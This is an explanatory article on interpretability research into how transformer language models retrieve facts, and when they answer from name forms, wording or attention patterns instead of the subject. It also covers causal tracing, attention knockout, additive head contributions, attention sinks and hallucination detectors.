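# When language models stop attending to the subject of a question and answer from context cues

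## What does it mean for a model to answer without using the subject?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and a chatbot builds its answers by repeating that step. The training text contains many statements of fact, so the model learns to complete many of them correctly. It is just as fluent when it completes statements about people it has no information about.

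*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) shows the difficulty with two short prompts. The first is "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model may complete with "Sweden". This is correct for Lindgren, the children's author, but the model could have used either something it stored about her during training or just the look of her name, since most people with Swedish-sounding names come from Sweden. The second is "Adam Doe was born in", with the completion "London". Adam Doe isn't a particular person, but "London" follows "was born in" so often in the training text that the wording alone makes it likely.

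A reader who sees only the answer "Sweden" cannot tell whether the model remembered it or guessed well. The difference matters when the next question is about a Swede called Maria Lopez, because a guess could easily be wrong. Researchers who can examine a model's internals can measure how much the answer depends on the words "Astrid Lindgren". Most of them use open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers inside the model) anyone can download. The models used in this research have roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters.

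### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words: one older model splits the surname "Marais" into "Mara" and "is". Each token has a position in the sequence, and at each position the model keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers that starts out as a representation of the token itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of these models, describe this vector (the "residual stream") as a shared channel. The model is a stack of layers, and every layer reads the vector and adds to it:

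new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Because the layers only add, a late layer can still find what an early one wrote, and researchers can ask which component supplied what.

Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head scores the positions it can attend to and converts the scores into attention weights, which sum to one. It then multiplies the content it takes from each of those positions by the weight and adds the total to the vector at the receiving position. Suppose a head at the end of the Lindgren prompt gives the surname a weight of 0.3. How much this changes the answer depends on the content the head takes from the surname, and if there is almost none, the effect is small despite the weight. Researchers therefore distinguish the attention weight from the attention contribution, which is the vector that the head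 actually moves. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that in models that continue text, heads attend only to the current position and earlier ones.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes one position at a time, without access to the others. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with the Golden Gate Bridge. Once a head has carried "Golden Gate" to the position of "Bridge", an MLP can combine the two into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Barez and colleagues, MLPs often retrieve facts as well.

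After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token. In the Lindgren prompt, the last token is "in", so information about Lindgren can affect the answer only if attention carries it to that position. This is why researchers study subject attention, which is attention from the last position to the tokens of the name. But the information can also reach "in" indirectly, through the positions of "was" and "born", so a low direct weight does not by itself prove that the name had no effect on the answer.

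Researchers usually write the facts they test as triples: a subject (Astrid Lindgren), a relation (born in) and an attribute (Sweden). For example, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) takes triples from the public database Wikidata and turns each into a prompt, using one fixed template per relation. The wording of the relation is then the same for every subject, so a model can learn what tends to follow it regardless of the subject.

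### Three failures that look alike

At one extreme, the model ignores the subject's tokens and answers from everything else. Saynova and colleagues sort predictions into generic language modelling, guesswork, heuristics and exact recall. They generated names that match nobody in Wikidata, such as "Balo Windhair". GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, completed "Balo Windhair has a citizenship of" with "Canada". To see where such an answer might come from, they replaced the name with "He" or "She" and checked whether the same answer was among the ten most likely completions. If it was, they attributed the answer to the wording. They acknowledge that this evidence is only suggestive. The check shows that the wording could have produced "Canada", but it doesn't show that the name had no influence.

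A model can also read the name and use only its form. The same GPT-2 XL gave Japan as the country of citizenship of the invented "Hirashima Hideyoshi", about whom it had no stored fact. The classic examples come from *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019), which asked BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks, for the native language of five French-speaking actors. BERT gave French for Jean Marais, which would look like knowledge without the other four answers: Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez, English for Annick Alane and Albanian for Orane Demazis.

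Names carry a lot of information about nationality. In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, Inoshita (2026) trained a simple classifier only on short runs of letters, and it picked the correct nationality from 99 options 48% of the time, compared with about 1% for random guessing. GPT-4.1-mini reached 78% with the best prompt, but some of that lead may come from remembering people in the dataset, so the classifier gives a better estimate of how much spelling alone reveals. Counting a model's correct answers about birthplaces or nationalities therefore partly measures how well it guesses from names.

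The remaining failure differs in that the model does retrieve stored knowledge about the subject, but picks the wrong item. Cheang and colleagues give the example of "Barack Obama was born in the city of", completed with "Chicago". Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name appears near "Chicago" in a great deal of text. The association is real and specific to Obama, but it does not give his birthplace.

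If a model ignores the subject, its answer stays the same when the name in the prompt is swapped. If it goes by the form of the name, any other Japanese-sounding name will still give Japan. "Chicago" should disappear when someone else's name replaces Obama's. Real cases are less clear-cut. Cheang and colleagues also give the prompt "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", with "Portland" as the sort of answer a model gives when it has no information about her. Both the phrase "the city of" and the English-sounding name point towards an American city. GPT-2 XL linked the invented "Nina Schopenhauer" to philosophy, presumably by retrieving information about Arthur Schopenhauer.

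This distinction limits what attention to the subject can reveal. To answer from a Swedish-sounding name, a model has to move information from the name to the last position, just as it does when it recalls facts about Lindgren. To answer "Chicago", it has to move a lot of information. Only a model that doesn't use the subject can answer without this transfer, so a warning signal based on low subject attention would mainly detect that one of the three failures and could easily miss the other two.

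### Shortcut learning

Researchers studied the same pattern in other neural networks before they turned to factual questions. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many separate failures under the idea of a shortcut, a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data and fails when conditions change. For example, if most training photographs of cows show them on pasture, a network can score well by detecting grass, and the problem goes unnoticed until the network is tested on a cow on a beach. In language, BERT did better than chance at picking the right line of argument in one dataset by checking for the word "not". When researchers removed such superficial cues from the data, its performance fell to chance.

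A shortcut is a rule that fits the training data and passes a test on fresh data of the same kind, but is not the intended rule. An ordinary test set cannot separate the shortcut from the intended rule, because cows and grass appear together there too. Separating them takes examples in which the two cues disagree, such as Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. Geirhos and colleagues argue that a larger dataset does not solve the problem, since cows really do stand on grass most of the time and the correlation survives in any quantity of photographs. They advise experimenters to credit a network with a high-level ability only after ruling out a shortcut. By that standard, answering "Sweden" for Astrid Lindgren is weak evidence that a model remembers where she was from.

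The analogy is imperfect. A network that detects cows by looking for grass could have used the cow itself, but a model completing "Adam Doe was born in" has no better option. It was trained to predict likely text, and "London" is a sensible prediction. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as intended depends on who is judging. A likely continuation becomes a problem when a person reads it as a statement of fact, and the problem is worse when the model had the fact but still answered from the cue.

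### Confabulation and other errors

A confabulation is a specific, plausible and false answer that a model gives without knowledge to support it. Clinicians use the word for the false accounts that some patients give, without intending to deceive, to fill gaps in memory. "Hallucination" is a much more common term, but a much vaguer one. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Other definitions include unfaithful summaries, reasoning errors and even admissions of doubt.

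Recent definitions of confabulation disagree. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) define a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model given identical instructions sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. They distinguish confabulations from errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them, from lies in pursuit of a reward, and from systematic failures of reasoning.

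Kim and colleagues define confabulation in almost the opposite way. They repeat each question with different phrasings, instructions and sampling settings. If any variant produces the correct answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. If none does and no answer is hedged, they call it a confabulation. The wrong answers about sotorasib would be semantic illusions on this test, since another run produces the right one. Confabulation rates from the two papers therefore can't be compared.

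Their counts, which cover trivia and short factual questions put to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, are still informative. With instructions that asked only for an answer, 36% of the errors were confabulations, 62% were semantic illusions, and 2% came with some expression of doubt. When one of the instructions allowed "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. Much of the confabulation therefore depended on an instruction that left no room for doubt. The drop slightly overstates the change, because a question no longer counts as a confabulation if the model admits doubt in any one of the variants.

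The hard part of any definition is establishing that a model answers "without knowledge". Kim and colleagues treat their confabulation rate as an upper bound, since one more paraphrase might always elicit the right answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) shows that even much larger models can fail to recall many facts they have stored. The study took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model could complete the original passage when given the text up to where the answer appears. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% of them from plain questions unless they first worked through intermediate steps. The recall test was strict, because a model had to pass four differently worded questions, two of which gave the answer and asked for the subject. Still, a wrong answer alone is poor evidence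 that the model hasn't stored the right one.

Invented names avoid this problem because the model can't have stored any facts about them. For real people, whether an answer is a confabulation depends on what the model has stored. "Italian" for Ceccaldi is a confabulation if BERT had stored nothing about him. "Chicago" for Obama is hard to call a confabulation, given how much a model has stored about him. Cheang and colleagues classify hallucinations by how much the false answer depends on the subject, calling them associated if it depends heavily and unassociated if it hardly does.

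### Scoring a detector

A detector of false answers gives each answer a score, with higher scores for more suspicious answers. The usual measure of a detector's quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. The AUROC is also the main metric of *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that compares 16 such detectors.

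Say a detector gives three false answers the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three correct answers 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. That makes nine pairs of one false and one correct answer. The false answer with 0.9 scores higher than all three correct ones, and those with 0.6 and 0.4 each score higher than two. The false answer therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A tie counts as half a pair, as in the formula in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026). Perfect separation gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. A result well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rate correct answers as more suspicious than false ones.

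Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and measured how much their meanings varied. Across 30 combinations of task and model, with open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, this measure detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a simpler uncertainty measure that ignores meaning. AUROC measures only how well the scores rank wrong answers above correct ones. It doesn't determine what threshold to use for flagging answers, or how many correct answers would be flagged along with the wrong ones.

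## How does a model retrieve a fact about a subject?

Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL predicts "Seattle". The city's name isn't in the prompt, so it has to come from the model's parameters and reach the prompt's last position before the model makes its prediction. Researchers have traced much of this route by disrupting the computation at a chosen point and measuring how far the probability of the right answer falls.

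### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know which internal vectors the answer depends on. They ran GPT-2 XL three times on each prompt. In the first run they left the model alone and recorded the vector at every position and layer. In the second they added random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens, so that the model could no longer tell which building the prompt was about, and "Seattle" became less likely. The third run began with the same noise, but at one position and one layer they put back the vector from the first run and let the computation continue from there. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored vector carried information that the answer needed. Two differences in probability summarise the result:

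total effect = P(answer in the normal run) − P(answer in the noisy run)

indirect effect = P(answer in the noisy run with one vector restored) − P(answer in the noisy run)

Over 1,000 factual statements, the total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the subject and layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points on average. Vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, which is expected because the model computes its prediction from them. The strong effect in the middle of the prompt was a new finding. Its location at the subject's last token makes sense because that is the first position that can attend to the whole name.

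They then restored only what one type of component had added. At the last subject token, MLP outputs had an indirect effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. In another test, they restored a vector but kept the MLPs at that position in their noisy state. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers now had almost no effect, while restoring one in higher layers worked about as well as before. The MLPs between these layers therefore change the subject's vector in a way the answer depends on. Meng and colleagues proposed that the MLPs work like a lookup table, taking in a vector that identifies the subject and outputting stored properties of the subject. They could also rewrite the weights of a single MLP layer so that the model placed the Space Needle in Paris.

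### The three steps of recall

Causal tracing locates information but doesn't show how it moves between positions. To study that movement, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. This method blocks one position from attending to another by setting the score between them to minus infinity in every head, which makes the attention weight zero. They tested about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 XL answered correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple), and about as many for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They blocked attention across a band of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J), measured the relative change in the answer's probability, and repeated the test with the band at every depth. Blocking a single layer would show little, because the same information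 may cross at an earlier or later one.

Blocking the last position in the prompt from attending to the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest drop in the middle and upper layers. Blocking it from attending to the other words, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35–45%, and this effect appeared in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject does. This order was the same whether the prompt named the subject first or last.

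The 60% drop overstates the effect of blocking the subject. In GPT-type models, blocking the first position of the prompt makes the prediction worse whatever token is there, and in many of these prompts the subject comes first. When the first position was left visible, blocking the subject caused a drop of at most 40%. The correction is proportionally larger for the relation in some layers. Between layers 5 and 20 of GPT-J, the drop shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. The drops still peaked in the same places, so the finding about the order of events is more reliable than the size of the drops. The same problem affects any measurement of attention to a name at the start of a prompt, since some of that attention may have nothing to do with the name.

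From these and further tests, Geva and colleagues describe recall in three steps.

**The model adds related information to the vector at the last subject token.** Researchers converted this vector to word probabilities as if it were the model's final vector. For "Iron Man", the top words at layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger" and "Stark". For every subject, they then measured the share of the top 50 tokens that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, far above the share at other positions. Cancelling ten consecutive early MLP layers at that position reduced it by about 88%, while cancelling attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. This agrees with causal tracing on the importance of MLPs, but points to a larger role for early layers.

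In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject comes before the relation, and attention heads cannot use information from later tokens. The model therefore computes the vector for "Beats Music" without any information about the relation, so the vector has to contain many attributes at once.

**The relation reaches the last position.** Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, observed this step in Llama-3.2-3B, a newer model with 28 layers. They also read internal vectors as words, but at the last position. With a prompt such as "The official religion in Thailand is", the top word in the middle layers is often the relation word, "religion", and "Buddhism" replaces it later. At layer 16, the relation word was the top word in 43% of English prompts and 33% of prompts in five other languages. The correct English answer was most often the top word around layer 21, even when the prompt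 was in another language. Since the relation word was not the top word in more than half of the English prompts, either the step often takes a form that is harder to read or this method misses it.

**Attention extracts the attribute.** Geva and colleagues read the output of each attention layer at the last position as a ranking of tokens. In 68% of GPT-2 prompts and 77% of GPT-J prompts, at least one layer ranked the model's final answer first. Blocking attention to the subject reduced these figures to 30% and 28%. The attention layers do more than copy the strongest word from the subject's vector, because at the moment of extraction the answer ranked about 1,000th of some 50,000 tokens in that vector and first in the attention output. MLPs at the last position also produced the answer in 31% of GPT-2 prompts, so attention is the main route but not the only one.

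Attention heads store some of the mapping from subject to attribute. In 30% of the extraction events in GPT-2, the parameters of some head linked a token of the name directly to the answer. One frequently used head linked "Sven" to "Swedish", "Hiro" to "Japanese", "oglu" to "Turkish" and "Yuan" to "Chinese". Another linked the "van" in "Philippus van Limborch" to "Dutch" and "Amsterdam". Such a head will contribute "Swedish" for any Sven, including one the model has never come across. Guessing from the form of a name therefore seems to use the same step, and some of the same heads, as recalling a fact.

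### Four kinds of contribution

In this account, the relation acts as a query that picks the one right attribute out of the subject's vector. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) argue instead, in *Summing Up The Facts*, that several parts of the model each promote a whole set of words, and that the right answer is promoted most because it belongs to more than one set. They mainly studied the open model Pythia-2.8B, using 106 handwritten prompts about ten relations. Every prompt used was one for which the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions.

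Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every word a score called a logit. The final vector is a sum, and the step from it to the logits is close to linear, so one can calculate how much a single head's output adds to the logit of "Italy". This amount can be split into a part from the subject's tokens and a part from the relation's tokens.

They used this division to sort the heads. For a given relation, they averaged each head's contribution to the right answer over all prompts. They call a head a subject head if the part from the subject's tokens is more than ten times the part from the relation's tokens, a relation head if the ratio is more than ten to one the other way, and a mixed head otherwise. For example, a head that adds 0.50 from the subject and 0.04 from the relation is a subject head, since the ratio is 12.5. With 0.50 and 0.20 it would be mixed. They admit that the boundary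 is somewhat arbitrary.

Subject heads add attributes of the subject largely regardless of the question. One of them raises the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks which country he is from. This happens because the model extracts many attributes of the subject and uses other components to favour the right type of answer.

Relation heads, by contrast, raise the logits of many countries when the prompt contains "is in the country of", and of many sports when it contains "plays the sport of", by amounts that hardly change from one subject to the next. To check for any hidden influence of the subject, Chughtai and colleagues inserted the outputs of the top five relation heads from a prompt about one subject into a prompt about another. The model did no worse on average for sports, but for countries its preference for the right answer over the other subject's answer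 fell slightly.

Mixed heads draw on both the subject and the relation. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", one head in layer 23 added 0.96 to the logit of "Italy" from the subject's tokens and 0.30 from the relation's tokens. The MLPs at the last position behave much like relation heads. For a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the words they boosted most included Niger, Georgia and Zimbabwe, and they did not boost France in particular. The MLPs at the subject's last token have a different role, which is to supply the subject's attributes in the first place.

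The model's final predictions still reflect how it produced them. For the Colosseum, its top prediction was "Italy". The second was "Albania", a country with no particular link to the building, and the third was "Rome", which is linked to the building but isn't a country.

Across all the prompts, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%, leaving out several components that pushed the answer down. More than half came from relation heads and MLPs, whose direct contributions hardly depend on the subject. These shares don't measure how much each component helps separate the right answer from similar ones. A contribution that raises every country's logit equally puts countries ahead of other words, but it doesn't put Italy ahead of France. The balance also varies with the relation. Removing the direct contribution of relation heads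 increased the model's prediction error by 710% for "is in the country of" but by only 11% for a food's main nutrient, where subject heads and MLPs mattered far more.

### A worked sum

The following logits are invented, but the contributions for Italy have roughly the proportions that Chughtai and colleagues measured. The prompt is "The Colosseum is in the country of", and the example considers only three possible next words.

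| Contribution | Italy | France | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Mixed heads, from the subject's tokens | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed heads, from the relation's tokens | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| MLPs at the last position | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **7** | **5** |

France gets more than Italy from the relation heads, as a country that often follows "in the country of" might. Rome gets the most from the subject but nothing from the relation. Italy is the only word that gets a large contribution from both, and it ends up with the highest logit. The model turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these values over all candidates, which gives Italy 95%.

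If we multiply the first two rows by a factor that shrinks from 1 to 0 and leave everything else unchanged, Italy's total becomes 6 + 4 × factor, France's stays at 7, and Rome's becomes 5 × factor.

| Strength of the subject's part | Italy | France | Rome | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10 | 7 | 5 | Italy, 95% |
| Half | 8 | 7 | 2.5 | Italy, 73% |
| A quarter | 7 | 7 | 1.25 | Italy and France tie at 50% |
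| None | 6 | 7 | 0 | France, 73% |

When the subject's contribution falls below a quarter, the model answers France. France had a logit of 7 from the beginning, from components that also contributed to the correct answer, so no new process has started up to produce it. An answer from context cues can simply be the result of ordinary recall with too little contribution from the subject.

The change doesn't show in the probability, because France gets 73% with no contribution from the subject, the same as Italy had at half strength. A real model would spread some of this probability over many other countries. The sum also leaves out internal features that mark a subject as known, which influence whether a model answers at all.

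The subject can contribute less to the answer because the attention heads attend little to its name, or because the name's tokens carry little information about it, as we would expect for an obscure building about which the model has stored almost nothing. Attention weights would show only the first cause.

The additive account also applies to the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Honolulu and Chicago are both cities with strong links to Obama, so the relation and the subject each add to the scores of both. Only the sizes of these contributions separate the two answers, and if Chicago's link to Obama is stronger, more attention to his name makes the wrong answer more likely. This is an inference from the additive account, which Chughtai and colleagues tested on prompts where the model did well.

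### Where the account needs revision

In a larger model, Pythia-6.9B, Chughtai and colleagues found a head that did not fit the strict division between subject and relation heads. It attended only to the relation's tokens, yet it promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. They suspected that an earlier layer had already moved information about the athlete to the word "sport", where the head picked it up. They confirmed this by blocking the relation's tokens from attending to the subject, after which the head promoted the same sports for every athlete.

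Some of this happens in the smaller model too. In one head of Pythia-2.8B, the relation's tokens in the Colosseum prompt boosted "Italy" more than any other word. With the same kind of block, "Italy" dropped to 78th. In the Eiffel Tower prompt, "France" fell only from third to fifth. The amount of subject information that takes this indirect route therefore varies from prompt to prompt.

Most of the original evidence comes from GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia, which are now old. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho et al., 2025) repeated causal tracing and a form of knockout on 17 models of up to 14 billion parameters, with 100 correctly answered prompts per model. In GPT models and most Llama models, early MLPs at the last subject token mattered most, as in earlier work. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers at that position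 stood out.

Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models keep much of their factual knowledge in attention layers, but their tests gave conflicting results. Restoring early attention outputs in Qwen-2.5-1.5B helped a great deal. Yet the benefit of restoring a vector fell by only 8% when they held the most important attention layer in its noisy state, compared with 84% for the most important MLP layer. They put more trust in a third test, in which cancelling early attention outputs left the model with fewer predictions related to the subject. That result has another possible explanation, because early attention also gathers the pieces of a name at its last token. A model that cannot combine "Space" and "Needle" will fail to look up the building, wherever the facts are stored.

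Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, challenge the idea that a fact is retrieved at a particular layer. They tested two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on 2,000 prompts each that the model had answered correctly. First they froze the subject's vector at a given layer, so that all later layers used the same version of it, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. This was on average about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen, so the subject is ready early, as the three-step account predicts.

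Hochman and colleagues then tested which of the layers before that point the model needs. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they replaced Merkel's vector at some layers with the vector from the same prompt about Bill Gates, and checked whether the answer was still "German". The typical fact needed several layers, and in 33% of cases for Llama and 79% for Qwen, at least one layer in between could be skipped. In about 80% of cases a second, deeper set of layers would also work, though they caution that a normal run may never use it. This redundancy may explain why the best layer for editing a fact is often not the one where causal tracing locates it. If a fact passes through several necessary stages, an edit at any of them could work, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where the fact was stored.

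In another test, they gave the later layers the finished vector for the subject but kept the wrong person in the earlier layers. Llama then answered correctly in only 56% of cases, and Qwen in 44%. Later tokens evidently take information from the subject at several depths, some of them before its vector is complete, so measuring attention to the subject in a single layer would miss part of this process.

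The most direct revision of the additive account concerns the heads that read the subject. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied facts that change with time, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They used four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Ministral and DeepSeek families, changed either the year or the relation, and measured how attention to the subject's last token was distributed across the heads. In every layer of every model, changing the relation shifted this distribution more than changing the year did.

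They then picked the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject depended most on the relation, and removed only what these heads carried from the subject's last token to the last position. This changed the model's top prediction in 52% to 67% of the prompts it had answered correctly. Removing contributions of matching size from random heads in the same layers changed it in 8% to 12%. Chughtai and colleagues had found only a handful of heads whose attention to the subject depended on the question in an interpretable way, and considered this mechanism fairly unimportant, but it looks central in the newer models. Average attention to the subject across all heads could therefore stay level while the few heads that matter for a question stop attending to it.

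The study still supports the general idea that contributions add up. The year influences the answer in two ways. The subject's tokens attend to it, which shifts Ronaldo's vector towards that year's club, and the last position attends to it directly. Niwa and colleagues measured each effect with the other blocked. In three models the two effects summed to within 5% of their joint effect, and in the DeepSeek model the sum fell 7% short. Because the experiment tested the year and not the subject, it doesn't confirm the four kinds of contribution. It does show that the subject's vector can already contain information from earlier text, so attention to a name may bring in a context cue along with the fact.

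Nearly all these experiments use short, fixed templates, but Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, used natural sentences, in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier to recognise which of five relations a sentence expressed, using the vectors that attention heads produce just before the model names the answer. The classifier was right about 90% of the time, and about 65% of the time when it used only the part of those vectors that came from the subject's last token. Guessing would give 20%. Most of the information about the relation therefore comes from other words, as in the three-step account, but what the heads take from the subject also varies with the relation. These results show that the information is present in the vectors, but not that the model uses it.

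Most of these studies kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, which is a more serious limitation than the templates. Saynova and colleagues found that even these correct answers mix recall with lucky guesses. The account therefore describes success, and applying it to failure is largely extrapolation. Lu and colleagues examined errors on prompts in languages other than English. In 78% of these errors, the right answer never ranked first in the middle layers, even in English. The relation word also reached the last position less often than with English prompts. Both rates improved when the prompt included five worked examples. Recall can evidently fail because too little information about the relation reaches the last position, even when the model has the fact and the prompt names the subject.

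The order of the steps also depends on reading from left to right. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words anywhere in a text and lets every position attend to every other. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), its first attention layer merges the wording of the relation into the subject's vector. When the subject's tokens could attend only to the relation in that layer, 84% of the layer's effect on the answer remained, compared with 3% when they could attend only to themselves. The early MLPs in such a model therefore look up the subject using a vector that already includes the relation.

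## How can one measure whether an answer depended on the subject?

An answer depends on the subject if the model would have answered differently about someone else. The most direct test is to replace the name in the question and see whether the answer changes. Researchers who can examine a model's internals can also measure the attention weight on the name, the size of the attention contribution from it, and how much the prediction changes when they block attention to it. The attention weight is the easiest of these to obtain but the weakest evidence. Replacing the name and blocking attention to it give stronger evidence because the researcher changes something and observes the result.

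### Weight and contribution

In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) studied factual errors in Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 attention weights from the last position to each token of a name. When a name had several tokens, the researchers kept the largest weight in each head. Summing the weights instead would favour long names, and averaging them would favour short ones.

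The contribution also takes account of what a head moves. For one head and one token of the name, it is the vector

contribution = A × (x W_V) W_O

Here A is the attention weight from the last position to that token, and x is the token's vector after the previous layer. W_V and W_O are learned matrices that determine what content the head takes from x and how it writes it at the last position. Cheang and colleagues add these vectors up over all heads in a layer and all tokens of the name, then report the norm (length) of the sum.

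The following invented numbers describe one attention head at the end of two prompts, one about a famous person and one about an obscure person. The middle column gives the length of the content vector, (x W_V) W_O, before the head multiplies it by the attention weight.

| Token | Weight | Length of content | Size of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous prompt: start token | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
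| Famous prompt: name | 0.15 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Famous prompt: "born" | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Obscure prompt: start token | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Obscure prompt: name | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Obscure prompt: "born" | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |

The obscure name gets twice the attention weight of the famous one but contributes only half as much to the head's output. Someone looking only at the weights would conclude that the answer about the obscure person relied more on the name. The start token gets the largest weight in both prompts and contributes the least.

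*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) reports this pattern in BERT. The special token that separates two passages gets very large weights but adds little, because its content vectors are short. Weight and vector length tended to offset each other, with a rank correlation of −0.69 for that token. Rarer words also had longer content vectors (rank correlation 0.75), while the weights showed almost no relation to rarity. BERT therefore reduced the contribution of common words through shorter content vectors, not through smaller weights.

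The norm also has a limit, in that it measures the size of a head's contribution but not its direction, so a large contribution may favour "Sweden" or something irrelevant. Two heads can also make opposite contributions, which cancel when the vectors are added. To find out whether a contribution supports a particular answer, researchers have to calculate how much it adds to that answer's logit, as in the Colosseum example.

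### Attention sinks

The start token in the table is an attention sink, a token that attracts a large share of attention although it carries little meaning. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted the heads in which the first token receives more than 30% of the attention on average. These made up 77% of heads in GPT-2 XL and 99% in Llama 3 8B. The figure for Llama 3 8B was still 91% when the input was random tokens, so the effect depends little on the meaning of the text. In this model, the first token's content vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens.

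Because attention weights must sum to one, a head with nothing useful to move still has to put its attention somewhere. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that responds to an apostrophe just before the current token. When there is no apostrophe, it attends to the start token, whose content vector is the shortest, so the head changes almost nothing. The paper argues that such attention sinks keep a deep model from mixing its tokens together too much. In a typical prompt, Llama 3.1 405B puts almost 80% of its attention on the start token.

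If an attention sink takes 80% of a head's attention, the other tokens share the remaining 20%. A weight of 0.15 on a name is then three quarters of what is left, even though it looks low. An average over all heads also depends heavily on how many of them are idle.

Some models have a built-in attention sink that isn't a token. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b puts 34–48% of its attention on this sink, according to *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026). The weights on real tokens therefore sum to only 52–66%, and a researcher can't compare them directly with weights from a Llama model. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) points out that the built-in sink has no content, so a head can use it to skip a step.

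Sinks can also inflate the weight on a name at the start of a prompt, because they can form on the first token even when it is an ordinary word. Measuring the contribution does not fully solve this problem. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes the content that sinks supply as a vector that hardly changes with the input. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) reports that some sinks have long content vectors, which can dominate a head's output.

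### Blocking attention to the subject

Attention knockout tests whether the model needs what it takes from the name. Geva and colleagues recorded the drop in the probability of one answer. Cheang and colleagues instead compare the model's whole list of probabilities before the block, P, with the list after it, Q. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each list lies from the average of the two:

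M = (P + Q) / 2

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

KL(P ‖ M) = sum over all words of P(word) × ln(P(word) / M(word))

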